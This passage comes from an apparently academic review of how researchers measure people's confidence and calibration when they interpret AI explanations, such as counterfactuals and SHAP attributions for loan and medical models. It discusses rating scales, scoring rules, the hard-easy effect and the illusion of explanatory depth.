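Individuals can be miscalibrated even when the correlation is perfect and the average bias is zero. If the same four people had reported 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, the correlation would still be 1 and the average bias would be 0, but the lowest scorer would be overconfident by 6 points and the highest underconfident by 6. Conversely, if everyone is equally good and rightly 70% sure, their scores will differ only by luck, so the correlation will be about zero even though everyone is calibrated.

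A correlation across participants doesn't show much about how well each person's confidence separates their own correct answers from their wrong ones. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), which collected five-point ratings, found that more confident participants performed better. But the average meta-d′, which measures this separation within a person, was very small, at 0.09 in the group with human guidance and 0.13 in the group with AI guidance. These low values may reflect a hard task as much as poor self-knowledge, because meta-d′ also rises with accuracy.

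### What Likert ratings can and cannot show

The 21 points of overconfidence in the example depend on the assumption that a rating of 5 means 100%. If the participant instead thinks the loan model is hard to predict, and uses the five ratings to mean 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, the same answers and ratings give a different overconfidence score.

| Measure | Ratings read as 50% to 100% | Ratings read as 50% to 70% |
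|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 79.4% | 61.75% |
| Overconfidence | 21.4 points | 3.75 points |
| Brier score | 0.299 | 0.243 |
| Type-2 AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gamma | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The participant is badly overconfident under one reading and nearly calibrated under the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The AUC and gamma use only the order of the ratings, so they are the same under both readings and under any other that keeps this order, even one with uneven steps between ratings.

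Baranski and Petrusic describe the same difficulty in early psychology experiments, in which participants rated their confidence with letters from a ("certain") to d ("guess"). Those ratings can be compared with accuracy only at the two ends of the scale, since a guess between two options should be right half the time and a certain answer should always be right. A scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident" can't be compared with accuracy even at its ends.

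The most direct remedy is to ask for a percentage. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) recommends wording such as "75% confident I'm right" because it refers to an objective standard, though it warns that too many response options may make ratings less accurate. Switching to a percentage scale seems to have few drawbacks. Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy*, compared 4-, 5-, 20- and 100-point scales by grouping the longer ones into bins, so that a 4 on the shortest scale corresponded to 76–100 on the longest. The length of the scale did not change how accuracy rose with confidence. Both experiments tested memory for words or faces, which may be a more familiar task than predicting a classifier's output.

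The range of the percentage scale matters too. Some of Baranski and Petrusic's pilot participants realised just after responding that they had made a mistake, but could not report this on a scale from 50% to 100%. In the main experiment, which used a scale from 0% to 100%, about a tenth of the ratings were below 50%. With four possible answers rather than two, a guess is right only 25% of the time, so anyone guessing would have to overstate their confidence on a scale that started at 50%.

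If a study has already collected Likert ratings, the researchers can report accuracy at each level. In the example, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, so the participant was wrong about a third of the time when giving the highest rating. Readers can decide whether that is acceptable without translating the rating into a percentage. The figures need margins of error, because 13 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 43% and 82%.

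Ordinal regression makes fuller use of the ratings. It assumes that a continuous feeling of confidence lies behind each one, and that the person gives a higher rating whenever the feeling passes the next threshold. If x is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, a common version is

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − βx)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, and β is how much stronger the feeling is for correct answers. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps needn't be equal, and a more elaborate version can give each participant their own. In the example β is about 0.2 standard deviations. This is a statement about discrimination. The underlying scale has no connection to percentages, so ordinal regression can't recover the overconfidence that the Likert item failed to record.

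Payment can give people a reason to report percentages carefully, provided that the payment rule rewards honesty. Suppose a participant believes they have a probability p of being right and reports c. If the experimenter deducts a penalty equal to the squared error, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when c = p. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Someone who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. A rule that simply paid c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one would not be proper, because the same person would do best to report 100%. Proper rules work only if participants understand them and don't mind the risk. They also need a number to score, so they can supplement a percentage scale but can't rescue a Likert item.

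Whatever the rating scale, measured overconfidence depends on whether people rate their confidence in each answer or estimate their score on the whole test. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) cites a study of psychology students who got 72% of the questions right. Their average confidence in individual answers was 81%, 9 points too high, but their average estimate of the share they had got right overall was 63%, 9 points too low.

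### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. When each question has two possible answers, the switch usually comes at around 75% correct. Baranski and Petrusic found the effect even when people only had to judge which of two lines was further from a marker.

Differences in task difficulty complicate any comparison between studies. If participants predict a simple model correctly 90% of the time and a complex one 60% of the time, they will probably look more overconfident about the complex one. Any harder task would have given a similar result, so this difference alone wouldn't show that complex models inspire unjustified confidence.

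Part of the effect is arithmetic. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, treats it as a negative covariance between the proportion correct and overconfidence across tests. In the notation used here,

cov(a, c − a) = cov(a, c) − var(a)

The hard-easy effect, in which people seem overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Accuracy usually varies more, because each answer counts as either 0 or 1 while confidence stays between 0.5 and 1. Merkle shows that the effect appears even for someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question. Suppose a person is rightly 75% sure of each answer on two 20-question tests, and gets 14 right on one and 16 on the other. They seem 5 points overconfident on the "hard" test and 5 points underconfident on the "easy"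 one, though the difference was luck. Merkle concludes that almost any realistic judge will show the effect, so finding it can't support one theory of confidence over another.

The same arithmetic affects claims that the participants who understand a model least are the most overconfident. Bad luck lowers a participant's score, which by itself widens the gap between confidence and score. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) use a correction devised by Klayman and colleagues. It sorts people or topics by their accuracy on one half of the questions and measures overconfidence on the other half, so that the same luck can't affect both figures.

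### Noise that looks like overconfidence

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced this pattern with a model in which people report their true judgments with random error.

Random reporting errors can make a calibration curve too flat even when the person's underlying judgment is perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone is privately 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 60% confident in each of another 100, and 80 of the first set and 60 of the second are correct. For a quarter of the answers in each set, they mistakenly report the other figure. The answers they report at 80% then consist of 75 from the first set and 25 from the second. Of these 100 answers, 60 + 15 = 75 are correct, so the person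 looks overconfident. The answers they report at 60% are 65% correct, which looks like underconfidence.

Sorting the answers by their true probability instead makes the person seem underconfident about the easier questions, because answers with an 80% chance of being right receive an average report of 75%. Both patterns are regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other.

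Brenner and colleagues replied that this concerns only the shape of the curve. Mean confidence minus overall accuracy doesn't depend on which variable goes on which axis, and in the example it is 70% − 70% = 0 however one sorts the answers. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, similarly objected that people who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain.

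Noise in confidence ratings can shift their average when the scale has ends. A person who is purely guessing should report 50%. If the scale starts at 50%, any slip can only be upwards, so their mean confidence will be above 50% even if they know they are guessing. Similarly, slips from 100% can only be downwards. Using almost 40,000 responses to general-knowledge questions, Juslin and colleagues estimated that this error would produce 6 points of overconfidence at 50% correct and 6 points of underconfidence at 100% correct.

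At the 58% accuracy of the Likert example, this would come to about 4 points. Noise of that kind could account for all of the participant's apparent overconfidence if the ratings mean 50% to 70%, but only a fifth of it if they mean 50% to 100%. Noise may be larger or smaller when people predict what a model will do than when they answer general-knowledge questions, but 4 points is a rough guide to how much overconfidence a study on a hard task has to find before the result is interesting.

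Random error can look like overconfidence, so researchers can also estimate the noise in their own data. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, developed a method for comparing observed ratings with those expected from a perfectly calibrated person who makes random errors. Two of them had co-written the 1994 paper, and they still found clear overconfidence beyond what error predicted in a new study, so noise doesn't explain every case.

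### Which questions the researcher chooses

Researchers also disagree about how to select questions. Most people are surprised to learn that Rome is further north than New York. A quiz full of questions with surprising answers like this will make people look overconfident, because knowledge that is usually reliable leads them to the wrong answer. Some psychologists therefore predicted that overconfidence would disappear if researchers drew their questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities.

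Brenner and colleagues argued that choosing questions at random does not eliminate overconfidence. In an earlier experiment by Griffin and Tversky, people compared the populations of randomly chosen US states, and were 75% confident on average but 68% correct. Brenner and colleagues' own experiment resembles a test of whether people can predict a model. Participants read a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted how people with that profile had answered questions like whether they enjoy gambling. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. Brenner and colleagues also pointed out that the natural set of questions to sample from is often unclear.

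Juslin and colleagues later compared 95 samples of questions that researchers had selected with 35 samples of randomly chosen questions. Mean confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% for the selected questions and 72% for the random ones, so average overconfidence was 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random ones. Part of this difference arose because the selected questions were harder. But among hard samples matched for accuracy, overconfidence was still higher for selected questions, at 10 points compared with 5 for random ones.

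For counterfactual explanations, the natural set is easier to define, since the researcher can draw test cases at random from the applications that the model receives. Cases near the decision boundary show misunderstandings clearly, but a participant whose confidence suits typical applications will probably seem overconfident if tested only on these. The result would be poor evidence about the person's general confidence in their understanding, though still useful evidence about borderline cases.

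Even a fair sample of questions can mislead if the answers depend on one another. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who get no feedback should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the outcomes as independent. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that the loan model ignores debt, and the answers to ten test questions all depend on whether it does. The participant will get all ten right or all ten wrong. If 80% confidence is reasonable given the explanations they saw, there is still a one-in-five chance that the researcher will record 80 points of overconfidence.

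Recruiting more participants won't help if they all read the same explanations and draw the same wrong conclusion. Varying the questions and testing several models would help more. The example also shows why miscalibration does not prove irrationality. Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that inferring irrationality from miscalibration requires an account of how being rational relates to being right, which existing studies have not provided. Someone deciding whether an explanation is safe to give to loan applicants faces the same practical problem even if the applicants' mistake was reasonable.

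### Discrimination in decisions with AI

The same measures apply to a model's confidence scores. In *Metacognitive sensitivity* (2025), Lee, Pruitt and colleagues argue that an AI system should report its accuracy and its confidence in each case, and also how well its confidence scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Two medical classifiers might each be right 80% of the time. One always reports 80% confidence. The other reports 95% for half of the cases and 65% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated. A doctor who is right 75% of the time does best with the first classifier by always following it, which gives 80% accuracy. With the second, the doctor can follow the 95% outputs and decide the other cases alone. If the doctor is still right 75% of the time on those, overall accuracy rises to 85%, entirely because of the second classifier's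 discrimination, meaning that its confidence ratings separate the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be.

Lee and colleagues draw on an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people looked at the same faint visual patterns and had to agree on an answer. Pairs did best when they could tell each other how confident they were, but only if both partners were about equally good at the task. When one partner was much worse, working together hurt performance. A later study found a larger benefit in pairs whose confidence ratings better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues present a framework for experiments rather than new data, so it is still a hypothesis that this carries over to a person working with an AI system.

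Lee and colleagues also expect that a person might trust a system exactly as much as it deserves and still make poor decisions, because they combine its advice badly with their own judgment. How to present the scores is another unsolved problem, since few users would know what to do with a meta-d′ of 3.2. Lee and colleagues suggest a thermometer-style display, or five to ten minutes of training with one system that discriminates well and another that doesn't. They leave for future experiments whether any of this helps people more than being told how often the system is right.

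## Tests of whether people notice the limits of an explanation

An applicant can read the $40,000 explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that don't follow from it, such as that income counts for more than debt in the bank's model. Some researchers test for this mistake by asking people about claims an explanation leaves open and checking whether they realise they can't tell. Others ask people how well they understand a model, test them, and then ask again.

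### Claims that an explanation leaves open

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed explanations to 200 crowd workers in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, including blood glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). About half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to reach a score. The rest saw explanations of a single decision tree. Everyone saw four types of explanation, each of which left a different claim open. These are the claims for the decision tree:

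| Explanation | What it shows | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Raising BMI and age raises the predicted risk |
| Decision surface | How one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed | Those two measurements are the most influential |
| Counterfactual | A change in two measurements that would reverse one person's prediction | Those two measurements are the most influential |
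| Model architecture | The whole tree | Blood pressure had the most impact on this person's prediction |

Xuan and colleagues chose models simple enough to inspect. An explanation of a more complex model may be wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether a participant's mistake came from misreading the explanation or from an error in it. They also gave each explanation its own disease, model name and patient, so that participants couldn't use one explanation to answer questions about another.

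For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other. For example, one patient's counterfactual was that the tree would have predicted a low risk if their glucose had been 150 and their BMI 29. According to a note, this was the smallest change to the two measurements that would reverse the prediction.

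Some participants then saw the true, settled statement that a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result. Others saw the false statement that lowering BMI to 29 without changing glucose would have been enough. The open statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors. The correct answer is "cannot infer", because a counterfactual identifies a change that would alter the result but does not rank the features.

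Participants did much better on the settled statements than on the open ones.

| Explanation | Settled statements correct | Open statements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the coefficients in Xuan and colleagues' regression. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than chance on the open statements for every explanation except the counterfactual. They usually drew a definite conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

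Xuan and colleagues call comprehension "a double-edged sword" because the two explanations that people understood best, and rated easiest to understand, were also the ones they over-read most. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just four types of explanation. The model architecture explanation also doesn't fit the pattern very well, since people found it hard to understand but still over-read it more than the counterfactual explanation.

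The results for individual participants give another reason to doubt that understanding an explanation keeps people from reading too much into it. Participants who got more of the settled statements right did not do significantly better on the open ones. Those with a technical background scored slightly higher on the settled statements (2.74 out of 4, compared with 2.46 for those without) but not significantly differently on the open ones. More educated participants did better on both. But each score came from only four answers, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

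### How sure people were when they over-read

Average confidence was 72 for the settled statements and 67 for the open ones. Accuracy, averaged across the four types of explanation, was 64% for the settled statements and about 28% for the open ones. If we treat the confidence ratings as percentages, participants were overconfident by about 8 points on the settled statements and 39 points on the open ones.

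Participants may not have meant exactly 67% by a rating of 67, but loose use of the scale can't easily explain a 39-point gap. Part of the gap probably comes from the hard-easy effect. Like the question about Rome and New York, these questions also have tempting wrong answers, because a feature that would have changed the result seems likely to be important. The finding is therefore good evidence that people read too much into these explanations, and do so with some confidence, but weaker evidence that they are generally overconfident about what explanations show.

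Xuan and colleagues describe confidence in the settled statements as well calibrated because people who answered correctly were surer than people who didn't. This was true of all four types of explanation, but it shows discrimination rather than calibration. On the open statements, the relationship reversed for feature importance and model architecture, where people who misread the explanation were significantly surer than those who read it correctly.

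About 61% of participants misread the open statement by reading too much into the counterfactual. Their confidence did not differ significantly from that of participants who recognised the statement as open. The paper's general conclusion, that people are overconfident when they misinterpret explanations, needs qualifying for counterfactuals, because the study doesn't show that misreading one makes people more confident than reading it correctly.

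Even the reversal for the other explanations may have a simpler cause. People who choose "cannot infer" may be generally less confident than people who choose "true" or "false", because the answer feels like an admission of ignorance. Since "cannot infer" is the correct answer for every open statement and for no settled one, correct answers would then come with higher confidence than wrong ones on settled statements and lower confidence on open ones, whether or not confidence reflected how well people had read the explanation.

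Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident participants chose "cannot infer" more often. These participants chose it 1.95 times out of eight, compared with an average of 1.875, a negligible difference. However, this check compares different people, and each person might still choose "cannot infer" more often when they are less confident. A better check would compare confidence in correct and incorrect "cannot infer" answers. The study's data are public, so another researcher could do this.

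### Problems with "cannot infer"

Few surveys offer "cannot infer" as an answer, and people may assume that any question they are asked has a proper answer. Someone choosing at random would have picked the option 2.67 times out of eight, so participants were rather reluctant to use it. Judging by the accuracy figures, they chose it for about 28% of the open statements, where it was right, and about 19% of the settled ones, where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.3, so participants were poor at telling open statements from settled ones, but their reluctance to choose "cannot infer" also lowered their scores on the open statements.

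The relatively good result for counterfactuals is harder to interpret because participants rated them the least sufficiently detailed of the four explanations, about 0.8 points below feature importance on a seven-point scale. Participants who felt that something was missing may have been readier to answer "cannot infer" to any question about a counterfactual. That would raise their score on the open statement even if they were no better at recognising which statements were open. Their low score on the settled statement is consistent with this, although it has other possible causes.

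One such cause is that the settled statements about counterfactuals required more reasoning than those about the decision surface, which participants could check by looking up two values on a chart. To reject the claim that a BMI of 29 would have been enough, a participant had to notice that changing BMI alone is a smaller change than changing both measurements, then use the note to conclude that this smaller change couldn't have worked. Without the note, the correct answer would have been "cannot infer", since participants can't infer anything about other inputs from a counterfactual that isn't the nearest one.

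A careful reader who overlooked or doubted the note would therefore have got the question wrong. There was some reason to doubt it, because FACE, the tool that produced the counterfactuals, looks for realistic and achievable alternatives, which aren't necessarily the smallest changes. Xuan and colleagues found similar accuracy on true and false statements, so the negative wording of the true one probably didn't confuse people. But the 53% score is close to what someone would get by ruling out "cannot infer" and guessing between the other two answers. It doesn't show that only half of people can understand a sentence like "with an income of $40,000 the loan would have been approved".

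For each combination of model and explanation, the study had only one open statement and two versions of the settled one, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the question. For example, the feature-importance question was whether, according to the model, a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, and would expect a model trained on medical data to reflect this. Their answer of "true" counts as an error because the chart doesn't show the direction of the effect, but the statement may well be true of the model. A similar question about an unfamiliar measurement might have had a different result.

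Someone who draws a conclusion that an explanation doesn't support may still be right about the model. For example, BMI and glucose may really have been the most influential factors for the patient in the counterfactual. The statement about model architecture is also debatable. Someone with the whole tree and the patient's measurements has everything that determines the prediction, so whether they can work out which feature had the most impact depends on what "impact" means. These problems make the ranking of the four explanations much less certain, but they don't overturn the basic finding that people rarely recognise an open question.

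### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often feel that they understand how something works until they try to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn a seven-point scale, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of them, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

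Rozenblit and Keil used several versions of this procedure and found that people gave lower ratings after writing their explanations. The method is attractive for research on AI because it compares each person's earlier and later ratings, so the researcher doesn't need to decide what test score a 5 out of 7 should correspond to.

People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), which questions Rozenblit and Keil's conclusions, describes this illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. If this pattern carries over to AI, an applicant might judge quite accurately whether they know what to do about a refusal, which is a procedure, but still overestimate how well they understand the way the model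 works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four causes that psychologists have proposed:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. While looking at a device they can see how the parts fit together, and they don't realise how much of this they will lose when it is out of sight.
- They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who can list the features of a loan model may feel that they understand its decisions.
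- They don't know what a complete explanation would look like. It is easy to tell whether one knows the capital of France, but hard to tell when one has finished explaining a random forest.
- They have little practice at giving explanations, so they rarely discover that they can't.

Chromik and colleagues expected the first two causes to matter most for explanations of individual predictions. Users might remember a few striking cases as general rules and notice the exceptions only when they tried to apply those rules. They might also see which features the model uses and in which direction each one pushed a few predictions, but overlook how the features interact.

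People's ratings may also fall because they change their minds about what the question means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses the idea that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher intended. "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?", as when someone is trying to pair a phone with a speaker. A person who knows how to use a device might accurately give themselves a high rating on that question, then a lower one once the researcher makes clear that the question is about the mechanism.

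The same ambiguity affects any survey that asks whether people understand a model. Applicant A, who needs another $5,000 of income, might say "yes, completely" and mean only that they know what would have got them the loan.

### Learning a loan model one prediction at a time

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants played a private lender on a website where individuals ask to borrow money. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, each with the model's predicted risk and an explanation from SHAP, a widely used method for attributing a prediction to its features. For each request,

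predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the features' contributions

where 32% was the share of loan requests in the dataset that had defaulted. Red cells raised the prediction and blue cells lowered it. For example, one applicant's three or more dependents lowered their predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

The sum is exact for each request, but the contributions can change from one request to the next. Three dependents might lower the risk by 7 points for one borrower and hardly affect it for another with a different credit history. To predict new cases, participants had to work out such interactions from the examples. They could load another 16 requests or enter a made-up borrower and watch the prediction change.

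Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part on a video call with a moderator. Another 107 crowd workers, nearly all with degrees, did the study on their own. Everyone rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant they could name the model's features and what it predicted, 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they understood the importance of individual values and possible interactions.

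| Average rating of understanding | Moderated | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted the model's output for a new borrower by choosing one of five risk bands, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so both groups had learned a little.

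At the end, 25 of the 40 moderated participants (63%) and 77 of the 107 crowd workers (72%) gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations. The crowd workers' average rating was lower at the end than at the start, before they had seen any explanations.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. One quickly decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of other features, and only later found a case that contradicted this. Another concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, overlooking the effect of gender. Several found it hard to know whether an unusual case was an exception or part of a general pattern. Someone who has seen one counterfactual and wonders whether it applies to the next applicant faces roughly the same problem, but these participants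 had dozens of explanations and a tool for trying out new cases.

### What a falling rating means

Only the moderated group showed a drop like the one in Rozenblit and Keil's work, where explaining is enough to make people doubt their understanding. In that group, 19 of 40 participants lowered their rating after writing their explanation. Among the crowd workers, 27 of 107 did so, and the average rating did not change significantly. Chromik and colleagues suggest that self-explanation works only when people put effort into it, and the moderated participants spent longer writing (10.9 minutes versus 6.7). But the two groups also came from different places and only one had a moderator watching, so effort may not fully explain the difference.

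The crowd workers' ratings fell mainly after they learned how few questions they had got right. The drop suggests that they had expected to do better, which is a form of overconfidence, although a score of three out of eight would naturally make someone less sure of themselves. Their confidence in individual test answers also suggests overconfidence, since it was higher on average than the moderated group's even though their predictions were further from the model's.

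The size of the drop is much harder to interpret. A rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and someone could understand that and still choose the wrong risk band. Two of the borrowers in the test had predicted risks of 68% and 69%, so anyone who chose 41–60% got no credit for a fairly good estimate. On average, the moderated participants missed by 1.07 bands and the crowd workers by 1.22, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Some participants may have lowered a reasonable rating because the test required more than the scale had led them to expect. An easier test might have produced a smaller drop, or none, in people with the same knowledge. To separate these possibilities, the study would have needed a group that took an easier test or took the same one without seeing the results.

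Chromik and colleagues' results nevertheless show the risk of relying on a single rating. If they had stopped after the exploration stage, the explanations would have looked like a success, because the crowd workers' average rating had risen significantly from 4.33 to 4.75. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a similar increase. People rated both their understanding and their trust higher when visual explanations came with written ones produced by a language model. Such ratings can't show whether people understood the model better. In the loan study, the crowd workers did not take a test before they saw the explanations, so even there we don't know whether the rise of 0.42 points was justified.

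### Chatbots and counterfactuals

The way people receive an explanation may affect the illusion even if the words stay the same. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had set in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing.

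The gap between the students' predictions and their later self-ratings was largest in the ChatGPT group, whose explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who had received the texts directly. The texts were identical, so something about using the chatbot must have caused the difference. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers two possible reasons. People may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and they may overrate a shallow explanation if they think its source is an authority.

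A bank's chatbot might therefore leave an applicant more confident than a letter with the same wording would. But the students were not trying to understand a model's decisions, and each of the three groups had only about 34 students, so testing this would take a separate experiment.

Neither the loan study nor the chatbot study used counterfactual explanations. In 2026, two researchers proposed an experiment that would randomly assign people to see either counterfactuals or feature importance, and compare how much each group overestimates its understanding. They predict that counterfactuals will create a stronger illusion of understanding because they are more intuitive and may not accurately reflect the model's logic. They also expect experts in the relevant field to be less susceptible. The experiment has no results yet.

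Xuan and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect the opposite, because its participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance and were less likely to over-read them. But the over-reading in that study concerned a single claim, while the planned experiment is about people's sense of understanding the whole model, so the results could easily differ.

The proposal defines the illusion as the difference between perceived and objective understanding, so the researchers will need to measure both on the same scale. They could ask participants how many of the test questions they expect to get right.

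### Pairing one explanation with another

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that disclaimers are enough to stop people from reading too much into an explanation. A disclaimer tells people what the explanation doesn't show. For example, a doctor's software might add that its explanation applies only to this patient, and that glucose isn't necessarily the most important factor in other cases. But any explanation leaves so many things open that a complete list would overwhelm the reader. A disclaimer also tells people that they don't know something without helping them find it out.

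They propose complementary explanations instead, in which a second explanation corrects what people are most likely to get wrong after reading the first. In their example, a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution, which divides the prediction among the features as SHAP does, shows that cholesterol contributed most. The patient might wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that the smallest change that would alter the prediction is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. But a patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise matter most.

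When choosing a pair, a designer looks for a second explanation that adds something new without repeating much of the first, and that may give a broader or more detailed view. The two must still have enough in common for people to connect them. Xuan and colleagues reject pairing a counterfactual with global feature importance because they think the two have too little in common, since the first concerns a single person and the second the model's overall behaviour. The 2024 paper had recommended this pairing, and the advice changed without any new evidence from users.

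They also define the information that explanation Y adds to explanation X:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount that the two explanations share. The notation comes from information theory, where both quantities have exact definitions. Here H depends on things like the number of features and how the explanation presents them, and the paper gives no formula for it. The equation is a useful summary of what designers should aim for, but they can't yet use it to determine which of two pairs of explanations is better.

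Nobody has tested on users whether these pairs reduce misunderstanding. Xuan and colleagues plan to compare complementary explanations with simple disclaimers and to check whether a pair is too much for people to take in. The pairs may not help, because the explanation that Xuan and colleagues recommend alongside a counterfactual is the kind that Chromik and colleagues' participants struggled to generalise from. If applicant A also learned that their low debt had counted in their favour, they might realise that the $40,000 figure doesn't apply to someone with large debts. But neither explanation would show what applicant B needs to do, and reading both rather than one might make A feel better able to advise B.

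The test would also need different questions from those in the 2024 study. People who see a feature attribution can often work out which features were most influential in that case, so "cannot infer" is no longer the right answer to that question. A fair comparison needs some statements whose truth people cannot infer under any condition, such as that the same change would work for another person. It also needs statements they can judge from the explanation, because a disclaimer might make people answer "cannot infer" more often, which would raise their scores on the first kind of statement and lower them on the second.

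## Tests of whether people can predict the model, and how sure they are

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do with new cases. Some of these studies measure only accuracy, and others record confidence in a form that is hard to compare with accuracy.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used a simulated phone app, SafeLimit, which calculates whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. It applies a standard formula to five features: the person's weight and gender, how many units of alcohol they drank, over how long, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

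The 127 participants started by guessing the app's verdict on 40 people. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a text that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the verdicts on 40 new people, without feedback or explanations. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

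| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more accurate. Warren and colleagues worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it. But the control group, which saw no explanations, gave ratings that fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. More than half of the gap in satisfaction, and about half of the gap in trust, came from the causal group's ratings being lower than the control group's. The gaps may therefore reflect the weakness of one-line causal explanations as much as the appeal of counterfactuals.

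The counterfactual group's accuracy was significantly higher than the control group's, by 4.6 points. The causal group was halfway between them and not significantly different from either. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the counterfactual group's accuracy relative to the causal group's runs from about 1 point lower to 6 points higher, so the study does not show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

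The feature affected what people learned more than the explanation did. Each question told participants which feature to consider. All three groups did better on gender and stomach fullness, which have only two possible values, than on weight, units and duration. They improved from the first round to the second only on the two-valued features. This is discouraging for loan explanations, which are mostly about quantities such as income and debt.

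Warren and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of each prediction. Someone who got 64% right and was happy with the explanations may have expected to get about 64% right, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone was overconfident.

### Confidence in familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne used the same app in four experiments. Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

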